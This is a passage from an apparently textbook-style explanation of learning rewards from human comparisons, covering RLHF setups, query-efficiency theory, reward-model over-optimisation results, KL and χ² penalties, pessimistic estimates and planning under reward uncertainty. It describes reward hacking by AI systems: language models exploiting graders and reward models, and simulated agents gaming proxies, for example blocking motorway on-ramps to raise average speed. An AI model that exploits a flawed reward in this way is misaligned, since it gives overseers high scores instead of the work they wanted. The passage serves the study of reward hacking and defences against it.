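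NVIDIA then used this reward model to train the language model, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16. An answer's reward is its average score from those two comparisons. If both answers in a comparison get the same score, the pair rating breaks the tie. The language model's hidden reasoning soon grew much longer, although it was not part of the reward model's input, so NVIDIA added a bonus for answers shorter than the others in the group. This made responses 30 percent less verbose without reducing accuracy.

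Later NVIDIA models use the comparisons differently. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) returns to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) collects new preference data and compares every answer with one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. It also averages scores on separate criteria instead of asking for an overall score. This training produced a specialist "alignment teacher", which the larger model, Super, learned to imitate in conversation.

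Other developers combine several kinds of reward. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports using three, each with strengths and weaknesses. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that output just a number give steady scores and train efficiently, but a language model can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models resist this better, but their scores vary more. Z.ai also added answers by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

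*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest in reducing the role of human comparisons. For tasks that a program cannot check, DeepSeek's developers replaced reward models that output only a number with written rubrics, which the language model itself uses to judge answers. Reinforcement learning improves both how the model judges and how it answers, with only a small set of human annotations. Much of the information about what people want then comes from the rubrics and from what the model already learned from human writing, so errors in what it learned about human preferences can affect both its answers and its judgements.

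### Asking only when the candidates disagree

In practice, developers decide from experience how many comparisons to collect. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, study how many a learner needs in theory. They put an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a person. The algorithm requests a reward for each run, as it would in a task with an observed reward, and the interface supplies one.

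The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and a reference run produced by acting at random. It also needs to know the link function, the curve that converts a difference in reward into the probability of an answer. For each run that the algorithm submits, it follows these steps:

1. It computes how much better or worse the run is than the reference according to each remaining candidate.
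2. If the candidates nearly agree, it returns one of their answers and asks the person nothing.
3. If they disagree, it asks for many comparisons between the run and the reference, and converts the share of answers favouring the run into a difference in reward.
4. It returns that difference as the reward, and discards the candidates that fit the differences measured so far too poorly.

Suppose the reference is a trip by the path, and the candidates have values of *w* from 1 to 9. If the robot takes the path again, the reward difference is 0 under every candidate, so no question is needed. If it crosses the lawn, the difference ranges from +2 to −6 across the candidates, so the interface asks for comparisons. If 10 percent of answers favour the lawn, the difference is −2.2, and only candidates with *w* near 5.2 remain, so the robot can cross the lawn a thousand more times without another question.

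The theorem covers any algorithm that still works when every reward is off by up to some amount *g*. With the interface, it finds a nearly optimal policy in the same number of runs as it would need if it could observe the reward. The number of questions is at most about

d² / (α² g²)

leaving out logarithms. Here *d* measures the complexity of the set of candidates. It is roughly the number of times a new run can surprise a learner that has already fitted all the earlier ones, and for a weighted sum of *k* features it is about *k*. The smallest slope of the link function is α. The length of training doesn't appear in the formula.

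How much this saves depends on the reward. If each of the SA pairs of state and action has its own unknown reward, *d* is about SA. For episodes of H steps and a permitted loss of ε, the bound is then H²S²A²/(α²ε²) questions, which is often more than the H³SA/ε² episodes that the algorithm needs. But if the reward is a weighted sum of five features, the S²A² in the bound becomes 25, which makes the bound 4 million times smaller when there are 1,000 states and 10 actions.

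Wang and colleagues compare the interface with two simpler approaches. The first asks the person about every run. It also needs no extra runs, but the person's work grows with the length of training, and the algorithm has to wait for each answer. The second, used in standard RLHF, learns the whole reward before training starts, which requires recordings that cover everything the agent might later do. If those recordings don't already exist, collecting them is at least as hard as reinforcement learning. The reward model for the agent that played endless rallies in Pong lacked this coverage.

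The bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the totals of two ten-step runs can differ by as much as 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only about one answer in 22,000 would then favour the worse run, so measuring the difference would take a huge number of answers. The slope α is also about 1/22,000 at that difference, which multiplies the bound by nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis would use the slope near the comparisons actually made. Judging single steps would keep the differences small, but in the 2017 robotics experiments, single frames would have required many more comparisons than clips to get the same results.

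The interface also requires many independent answers to the same question. One person would probably give the same answer each time, so in practice it would need many people or many similar runs.

Wu and Sun's algorithm pairs a run of the latest policy with a run of the policy before it. Wu and Sun argue that this is better than taking both runs from the same policy, because those runs become more alike as the policy settles, and comparing them then reveals little. The algorithm requests a comparison of each pair at most once. It draws random reward functions from those that are plausible given the answers so far, and requests the comparison only if these functions differ enough on the two runs. In linear MDPs, it balances regret against the number of comparisons nearly optimally, and its running time is manageable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its guarantee also weakens exponentially with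 the length of the runs.

### When the answers do not determine the best policy

The interface needs a known link function whose slope never falls to zero. Wang and colleagues use examples with three outcomes to prove that neither condition can simply be dropped.

In one example, people always prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. An agent can either get B for certain or take an even gamble between A and C. These two rewards both fit the answers perfectly:

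| Reward | A | B | C | Average for the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that fits | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | B for certain |
| Another that fits | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | The gamble |

More answers would not help, because they show the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another. Inconsistent answers would also show the size of these differences, as a noisily rational courier's choices did. If actions have predictable results, the order is enough, since the agent can choose the run that people like best. A person could also settle the matter by comparing B with the gamble itself, but the theorem covers only questions about runs that have already happened.

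The other example shows that inconsistent answers are not enough if the link function is unknown. Suppose people prefer A to B 70 percent of the time, B to C 80 percent and A to C 90.3 percent. The Bradley–Terry model explains this with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different curve, made of straight lines that become less steep for large differences, explains it equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now the agent can choose between B and a gamble with a 61 percent chance of A and a 39 percent chance of C. The gamble averages −0.024 under the Bradley–Terry rewards, so B is better, but +0.005 under the others, so the gamble is. (The published proof has the two chances the other way round, which would make B better under both.)

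The problem comes from the shape of the curve, since a wrong β would only rescale the rewards. The two curves here predict exactly the same answers about these outcomes. Choosing the wrong one would lose little in this example because the margins are tiny, but in the example with perfectly consistent answers, the loss could be as large as the stakes.

### Preferences that fit no reward

Every reward puts outcomes in a single order, so it implies that anyone who usually prefers A to B and B to C also usually prefers A to C. People do not always answer this way, as the psychologist Amos Tversky showed experimentally in 1969. A group can also break the rule when none of its members does. Suppose the lawn has three owners, and the robot could also use a road:

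| Owner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Path | Lawn | Road |
| Ben | Lawn | Road | Path |
| Carla | Road | Path | Lawn |

Two of the three prefer the path to the lawn, two prefer the lawn to the road, and two prefer the road to the path. If the robot pools their answers, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three routes the same reward. The fitted model then predicts even odds for every comparison, although the answers to each one split two to one.

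In such cases, Wang and colleagues replace the best policy with the von Neumann winner, a policy that does at least as well as any other when people compare their runs, meaning that people prefer its runs at least half the time. Such a policy always exists if the agent may choose at random. For the three owners, the von Neumann winner takes each route a third of the time. A policy that always takes the path does not qualify, because two of the three owners prefer the road.

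To find this policy, the agent can play against a copy of itself. The two act in separate copies of the environment, and a person compares the results. The preferred one gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. Each therefore has a task with an observed reward, except that the reward keeps changing as its opponent improves. Algorithms already exist for changing rewards, and Wang and colleagues prove that running two of them against each other leads to an approximate von Neumann winner. The proof applies when only the final state matters, as when someone judges a cleaning robot by how the kitchen looks afterwards. For preferences about whole runs, they adapt a different algorithm. The self-play method needs a comparison after every episode, so it lacks the interface's main advantage, which is needing fewer comparisons.

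If a reward does fit the answers and actions have predictable results, the von Neumann winner is also the best policy. When results depend on chance, the two can differ, because the von Neumann winner depends on how often people prefer a run, not how strongly. Suppose a shortcut saves the robot one minute nine times out of ten, but otherwise leaves it stuck for 100 minutes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer a successful shortcut to the path 73 percent of the time and would almost never prefer getting stuck. The shortcut would therefore win 66 percent of comparisons and be the von Neumann winner, even though it loses an average of 9.1 minutes per trip.

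## What happens when an estimated reward is optimised

Suppose the courier robot has correctly learned that crossing a lawn is as bad as 6 minutes of delay. It rates a trip as equivalent to 5 minutes of delay by the path and 8 across the lawn, and its ratings are correct for every trip in its data. Then it gets a new map with a third route, which goes through a greenhouse and takes 1 minute. The owners consider the damage from driving through the greenhouse as bad as 50 minutes of delay. No trip in the data went that way, so the robot's estimate has no term for greenhouses. The robot therefore rates the greenhouse route as equivalent to 1 minute of delay and takes it, although the correct figure is 51.

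Testing the estimate on more trips by the two familiar routes would not have exposed the error, because the estimate is exact for both. The planner found the error by searching for the lowest estimated cost. A route can have a low estimated cost because it is good or because the estimate is too low, and a wider search finds more routes of both kinds.

### A small error everywhere

Errors in the estimated reward do limited harm if they are small everywhere. If the estimate is within *e* of the true reward for every state and action, including those missing from the data, then the estimated value of any fixed policy is wrong by at most *e* + γ*e* + γ²*e* + … = *e*/(1 − γ). This bound is part of the simulation lemma, a standard result that also covers errors in the dynamics. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) refines the lemma.

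Let π\* be the truly best policy and π̂ the best policy under the estimate. Switching from the true reward to the estimate lowers the value of π\* by at most e/(1 − γ). Under the estimate, π̂ is at least as good as π\*. Switching back to the true reward lowers the value of π̂ by at most e/(1 − γ). Therefore

V^π\*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)

Regret can reach this limit. If the path takes 5 minutes and the lawn takes 7, an estimate of 6 for both is off by 1 minute, but the robot may cross the lawn every time and lose 2 minutes per trip. The bound is weaker for long horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step allows a regret of 2.

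### A small error on average

Training rarely provides such a guarantee, because it reduces the average error over the data. Suppose one recorded trip in 1,000 went through the greenhouse and the estimate still omits the damage. The average error is then 0.05 minutes. If no error exceeded 0.05 minutes, the robot would lose at most 0.1 minutes on a trip. It actually loses 46, because it now takes the greenhouse route every time, so the error occurs on every trip instead of one in 1,000.

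In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch. They measure a learned reward's error as its average distance from the true reward over the data, divided by the range of the true reward. They rescale regret to run from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is safe for an error ε and a regret limit L if every reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with a regret below L.

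Their main negative result is that a data distribution is unsafe if some policy with a regret of at least L visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than ε of the data. They prove this by constructing a reward that equals the true reward everywhere except on those pairs, where it equals the highest true reward anywhere. The bad policy is optimal under this constructed reward, yet the average error is still below ε because the two rewards differ on less than ε of the data.

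In a large environment, every data distribution may be unsafe. If 1,000 bad policies visit entirely separate state-action pairs, at least one policy's pairs make up no more than a thousandth of the data, however the designer collects it. These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward with low error exists, but they don't show that training will find it.

A low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data covers every state-action pair. If each pair makes up at least a share *m* of the data, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/*m* on any one pair, and the earlier bound then limits regret to 2ε/(*m*(1 − γ)). Fluri and colleagues prove that for any distribution with full coverage and any regret limit above zero, some positive ε is small enough. But with 1,000 states and 10 actions, *m* is at most 1/10,000, so the average error may have to be 10,000 times smaller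 than the largest error the designer could accept on a single pair. A language model can write so many different answers that this requirement can't realistically be met.

### The curves of 2022

To study what happens when a model optimises an estimated reward, researchers also have to measure the true reward. Collecting enough human judgements for this was too expensive for Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

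They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method moved from the original model by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

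Best-of-*n*: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that gain. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second where log d = α/β − 1. Beyond those points the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. The experimenters chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000.

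Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but the improvement did not follow as simple a formula. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

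For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the answers move away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learns to score longer answers higher from data in which longer answers are better, and still does so at lengths where they are not. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score is real, so the gold score keeps rising.

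The true reward does not always rise and then fall as the estimated reward is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding the same error to every score does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The paper also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

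The problem can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements of the answers used in place of the gold score.

### Measurements on newer models

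The pattern has persisted in newer models and with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical tasks with rewards from written rubrics and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark outside the training data. The proxy score kept rising, to 72 percent, but the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 steps and was lower by step 600. On science tasks, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

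In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments, with larger Claude models standing in for human experts. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. When each model instead trained on scores from a grader no stronger than itself, it began to over-optimise within a few hundred steps. Even the best checkpoints, which Ye and Benton needed the expert to identify, recovered only 8 percent of the possible gain for stories and 39 percent for plans.

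A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can be a poor guide to how well it works once a policy is optimised against it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in validation tests, generative reward models that reason before they score consistently beat those that only give an answer, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy is optimised against them.

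Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and carries no information about the rest. The best of 2M such draws is, on average, at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. A separate argument limits the gain from moving a KL divergence of K away from the original model to σ√(2K). Together they give

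gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37 percent. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. K should grow roughly as log(pM), because a smaller K wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one mostly risks exploiting errors.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 percent for a line in √M. A line in log M explained 99.0 percent, too close to tell which logarithmic rule is right, although √(log M) fit better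 for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. As in 2022, the gold scores came from a model, so none of these experiments measures how those scores differ from what people want.

### Staying close to a reference policy

The most common remedy is to subtract from the estimated reward, R̂, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is usually λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each option's reference probability by exp(R̂/λ) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

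Suppose the reference courier takes the greenhouse on one trip in 1,000 and the path on the rest, and the estimate favours the greenhouse by 4 minutes. The robot then takes the greenhouse on 0.7 percent of trips with λ = 2, 5 percent with λ = 1, and 75 percent with λ = 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern in general, with the effect of errors in the proxy growing exponentially as the penalty weakens.

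A KL penalty does not remove the mismatch that Fluri and colleagues describe, and they prove that similar failures remain possible with it. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the estimated reward for that answer is 18.4λ too high relative to all the others. The penalised policy then gives that answer about 99 percent of the time, even though the mistake adds less than 0.00002λ to the average error on the reference model's own answers.

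The evidence that the penalty improves on stopping early is also mixed. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is a stricter measure of distance. It averages the ratio between the new and the reference probabilities, minus 1, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. A robot that always takes the greenhouse has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the reference courier and a χ² of 999. This divergence directly limits the damage from errors, because

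average error under the new policy ≤ √((1 + χ²) × average squared error under the reference policy)

In the example, the average squared error is 50²/1,000 = 2.5, and √(1,000 × 2.5) is 50, exactly the error that the robot meets.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to bound the true reward. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one, with a correlation *r* above zero, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If gains are in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy, then

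true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least 1. If χ² rises to 25, the formula guarantees only that any loss of true reward is at most 1.25.

They apply the penalty to the states the agent reaches as well as to its actions. In one simulation, an agent gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and its proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. Giving slightly less each time hardly changes the actions, but the patients' glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. In another, the proxy for good traffic flow is average speed, and the agent raises it by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. The table gives the true reward for five tasks (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

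| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did worse than the reference policy on every task. The χ² penalty did best on all five, although its lead over KL was small for the language model, where penalising states adds nothing to penalising actions. These results use the best penalty strength for each case, which the experimenters found by measuring the true reward. A designer who lacks the true reward would have to set the strength some other way. Staying close to the reference policy also limits what an agent can achieve. An agent trained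 on the true reward scored −2.65 on the pandemic task, far above any of the penalised agents.

Best-of-*n* sampling has no separate penalty, so *n* must be large enough to find good answers but small enough to avoid answers that the reward model badly overrates. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound the regret of best-of-*n* by roughly C/*n* + ε√*n*, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's answers and C measures how rarely the reference model gives the good answers. Even with the best *n*, regret can be as high as about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves about ε when C is small. For ε = 0.001, these regrets are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

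Huang and colleagues reach the better rate by sampling from the policy that is optimal under a χ² penalty. An answer's probability then grows in proportion to how far its estimated reward exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-*n* rose and then fell as *n* grew, but their method's accuracy did not fall. Someone still has to choose the strength of the penalty, but after that, extra computing power does not make the answers worse.

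### Collecting new judgements

Closeness penalties keep the agent near the data. Designers can also extend the data to cover the agent's latest behaviour, by collecting new judgements on it and retraining the reward model. After one trip through the greenhouse, the owners would judge that route worse than the path, and retraining would remove the error.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that the final gold score rises by βd log *k* if *k* rounds of retraining divide the total distance *d* equally. Going from one round to four would add as much as going from four to sixteen. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

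*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a language model of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion, collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains faded after three. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but limited how much it could improve, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

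Ye and Benton got larger benefits from richer feedback, by retraining the grader at regular intervals on the expert's full written critiques of the model's latest outputs. For research plans, this recovered the whole gain from training on the expert's scores, with a tenth as many expert judgements. For stories, it recovered about 80 percent of that gain with as few as a twentieth of the judgements, and all of it with a third. Graders that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were much easier to exploit. Rewriting the grader's instructions without retraining it recovered at most about 35 percent of the gain for stories, and did no better than the original instructions for plans.

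New judgements correct an error in the estimated reward only after the agent has started to exploit it. A bad story does little harm before the expert reads it, but the robot would already have driven through the greenhouse by the time the expert judged its behaviour.

### Estimates that err low

If the robot overestimates the reward for entering the greenhouse, it goes in when it should take the path. If it underestimates that reward, it still takes the path. A reward estimate that is deliberately too low in unfamiliar situations can therefore be safe even though it is inaccurate.

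Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for estimated rewards. Their proposition has two conditions:

1. The estimate gives some near-optimal policy almost the right value, within ε.
2. The estimate is never higher than the true reward, for any state and action.

In the simplest case, the policy in the first condition is the optimal one, π\*, and the robot finds a policy π̂ whose estimated value is within ε′ of the best. Because the estimate is never too high, the true value of π̂ is at least its estimated value. That estimated value is at least the estimated value of π\* minus ε′, and the estimated value of π\* is at least its true value minus ε. So the regret is at most ε + ε′. If the policy in the first condition falls short of the optimum by ε̄, the published bound adds 2ε̄.

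Suppose the robot estimates that a trip costs 5.5 by the path, 12 across the lawn and 60 through the greenhouse, when the true costs are 5, 8 and 51. The largest error is 9, so the bound for errors in either direction limits the regret only to 18. Because every reward estimate is too low and the estimate for the path, the best route, is off by only 0.5, the proposition limits the regret to 0.5. The robot chooses the path, so its actual regret is zero.

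The original greenhouse example shows that the second condition is essential. In that example, the estimate was exactly right for the best policy but too optimistic about one other route. The first condition matters too. If the greenhouse were empty and a trip through it really cost 1, the same cautious robot would lose 4 minutes on every trip. The proposition would not apply, because the estimate would be off by 59 for the best policy.

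Zhao and colleagues' offline algorithm includes a penalty for sparse records to meet the second condition. The penalty is large enough to cover errors in the estimated dynamics and in the list of actions the expert takes, and the algorithm can calculate this penalty because it assumes limits on how large values can be. For the courier robot's original estimate to meet the condition, the penalty on the greenhouse route would have to be at least 50, so someone would need to know roughly how much damage a robot could do there. A penalty above 4 but below 50 would keep the robot on the path, but the proposition would not apply. For rewards learned from comparisons, Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that optimising the best-fitting reward can fail where optimising a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data covers good behaviour well enough.

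When reward models are neural networks, designers often train several and use the lowest or average score. This works if the models disagree where they are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models with similar scores on the training data can give sharply different ones elsewhere. It adds that using different random seeds or base models does not guarantee different errors in the places that optimisation reaches. If every model in the courier's ensemble scores trips only by minutes and lawn crossings, they all give the greenhouse route a score of 1, and taking the lowest score changes nothing.

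## Acting while the reward is still uncertain

A robot can act on several possible rewards at once by taking the lowest score from an ensemble. It can instead give each possible reward a probability, as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does, and plan with all of them in mind. How much this changes the control problem depends mainly on whether the robot can still learn more about the reward.

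### Planning with the average reward

If the courier robot assigns equal probability to *w* being 1 or 9 and will never get more evidence, it should take the path, just as it would if it knew that *w* was 5.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent in this position can always plan with the average reward. For a fixed policy π, let d(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later times discounted. The value of π under a reward *r* is the sum of d(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. If each candidate reward *r* has probability P(r), the average value of π is

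Σᵣ P(r) Σₛₐ d(s, a) r(s, a) = Σₛₐ d(s, a) r̄(s, a)

where r̄(s, a) = Σᵣ P(r) r(s, a) is the average reward. The right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary MDP with the reward r̄. So the best policy for r̄ also has the highest average value. It has the lowest average regret too, because the best achievable value under each candidate does not depend on π. The control problem keeps its old form, and the agent can solve it with any standard method.

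The proof of the published theorem works only for sums and averages of the regrets from different starting states. The theorem is also stated for other ways of combining them, such as taking the largest, but it is false for the largest regret because a policy can sometimes reduce it by making its mistakes in different states coincide under the same reward.

The argument assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, so that an even chance of 3 or 11 minutes is as bad as 7 minutes for certain. It also assumes that the candidate rewards share a scale. If *w* is 1, the lawn is better by 2 minutes, and if *w* is 9, the path is better by 6, so the path is better on average. But if someone had entered the first reward in units of six seconds, the lawn's advantage would count as 20 and the robot would cross the lawn. An observer can't infer the scale from behaviour without knowing β or fixing one of the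 weights.

Finally, the dynamics must not depend on the unknown reward. Suppose *w* is 9 when the ground is soft, and the robot then has to cross twice to complete a delivery. The average damage is (1 × 1 + 2 × 9)/2 = 9.5. Multiplying the average number of crossings, 1.5, by the average *w*, 5, gives only 7.5.

### What an answer is worth

Now suppose the robot can ask the owners for *w* before it sets off. Knowing *w* would lower the average cost of a trip from 5 minutes to 4, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 1 minute. If the answer will guide 100 trips, it is worth 100 minutes.

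The value of an answer falls as the robot learns. After the robot has seen one walker take the path, the probability that *w* is 1 is only 0.11. The answer would save 2 minutes if *w* is 1 and nothing otherwise, so it is worth about 0.2 minutes.

In general, the value of information is

average over answers of [ maxₐ E(r(a) | answer) ] − maxₐ E(r(a))

The first term is the average reward if the agent chooses after hearing the answer, and the second is the average reward if it chooses now. The difference is never negative, because the agent can ignore an answer. It is zero if no answer would change the agent's choice. If *w* were equally likely to be 4 or 9, asking about *w* would remove as much uncertainty as before, but the answer would have no value because the path is better in both cases.

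Imperfect evidence can be nearly as valuable as being told the answer. If *w* is equally likely to be 1 or 9 and β is 1, a robot that watches one walker before choosing has an average cost of 4.13 minutes. The observation is worth 0.87 minutes, compared with 1 minute for being told *w*.

Two answers can also be valuable together when neither is valuable alone. Suppose the lawn has two owners, each with an even chance of objecting, and crossing counts as 3 minutes if neither objects but 11 if either does. If the first owner doesn't object, crossing still averages 7 minutes, so the robot takes the 5-minute path whatever that owner answers. Asking both owners lowers the average from 5 minutes to 4.5. A robot that considers only one question at a time would never ask the first.

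### Beliefs as part of the state

To plan whole sequences of questions and actions, an agent can treat the unknown reward as a hidden part of the state that never changes. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only clues about the state. It keeps a belief *b*, which gives a probability for each candidate reward, and plans with a version of Bellman's equation:

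V(s, b) = maxₐ [ Σᵣ b(r) r(s, a) + γ E V(s′, b′) ]

Here *b′* is the belief after the agent has acted and seen the result. The first term is the average reward under the current belief. If nothing the agent sees can change its belief, *b′* always equals *b* and the equation reduces to planning with the average reward. Otherwise, an action that earns little reward can still be worth taking because it improves *b′*.

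Control engineers have studied this problem since 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum called it dual control. A dual controller must steer a machine while learning how it works, and the two aims can conflict. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) illustrates this with a system much like the cart on a rail. The next position is *x* + *bu* plus a random disturbance, and the controller does not know the motor's strength *b*.

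Suppose the controller's best estimate of *b* is 1, with a variance of σ², and it plans one push at a time with the cost weights equal to 1. If it ignores its uncertainty, it chooses u = −0.5x. If it minimises the expected cost, it chooses

u = −x / (2 + σ²)

At x = 10, the controller pushes with a force of 5 if it is certain about *b*, 3.3 if the variance is 1, and 0.001 if the variance is 9,998. A push of 0.001 reveals almost nothing about the motor. If the disturbances have a variance of 1, its result reduces the variance of the estimate by only 1 percent, so the next push is also tiny. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. A controller that plans at least two steps ahead can avoid it, because it accounts for how a larger first push improves the second.

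Feldbaum's framework also covers unknown rewards. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) studies a problem in which the loss contains an unknown number, and each input both incurs a loss and determines how informative the next measurement is. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) describes a controller that learns an unknown reward from measurements of it. A robot with a hidden reward gets no such measurements, so it has to learn the reward by asking people questions, watching them or acting in ways they respond to.

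Exact solutions are rarely computable. Even with one unknown number and two pushes, Klenske and Hennig found no formula for the expected cost and had to estimate it by sampling. The second push depends on the updated estimate of *b*, which is a complicated function of the first push and its result, and each further step complicates the expression more. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with the number of steps. A robot that can ask one of ten yes-or-no questions at each of 20 steps faces about 10²⁶ sequences of questions and answers. According to *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020), researchers have called the optimal dual controller "impossible" to calculate for real processes.

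Engineers therefore use approximations. One method from 1973 first plans a course as if the current estimate were correct. It then approximates the effect of future learning near that course and searches for the current input with the lowest approximate total cost. Klenske and Hennig extend this method to modern regression models.

### Planning for bad cases

Designers may not want a robot to be risk-neutral about serious harm. A worst-case planner scores each option by the candidate reward that rates it lowest. Another method uses the option's average reward across the candidates, minus a multiple of the variance. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) uses both methods.

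Suppose the robot has seen one walker take the path and another cross the lawn, so the probability that *w* is 9 has fallen to 0.02. Crossing then costs 3.2 minutes on average, and a risk-neutral robot crosses. A worst-case robot still plans for a cost of 11 minutes and takes the path. A robot that adds λ times the variance to the average cost takes the path when λ is above about 1.3. Unlike the variance method, the worst-case method ignores probabilities as long as *w* = 9 remains in the set of candidates.

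### A written reward as evidence

Caution helps only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. The robot that drove through the greenhouse had no term for greenhouses in its reward, and it treated the missing term as zero. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating a reward that a designer writes down as evidence about the intended reward, not as its definition. They assume that the designer had particular situations in mind and tended to choose a reward that led to good behaviour in them:

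P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × average intended return)

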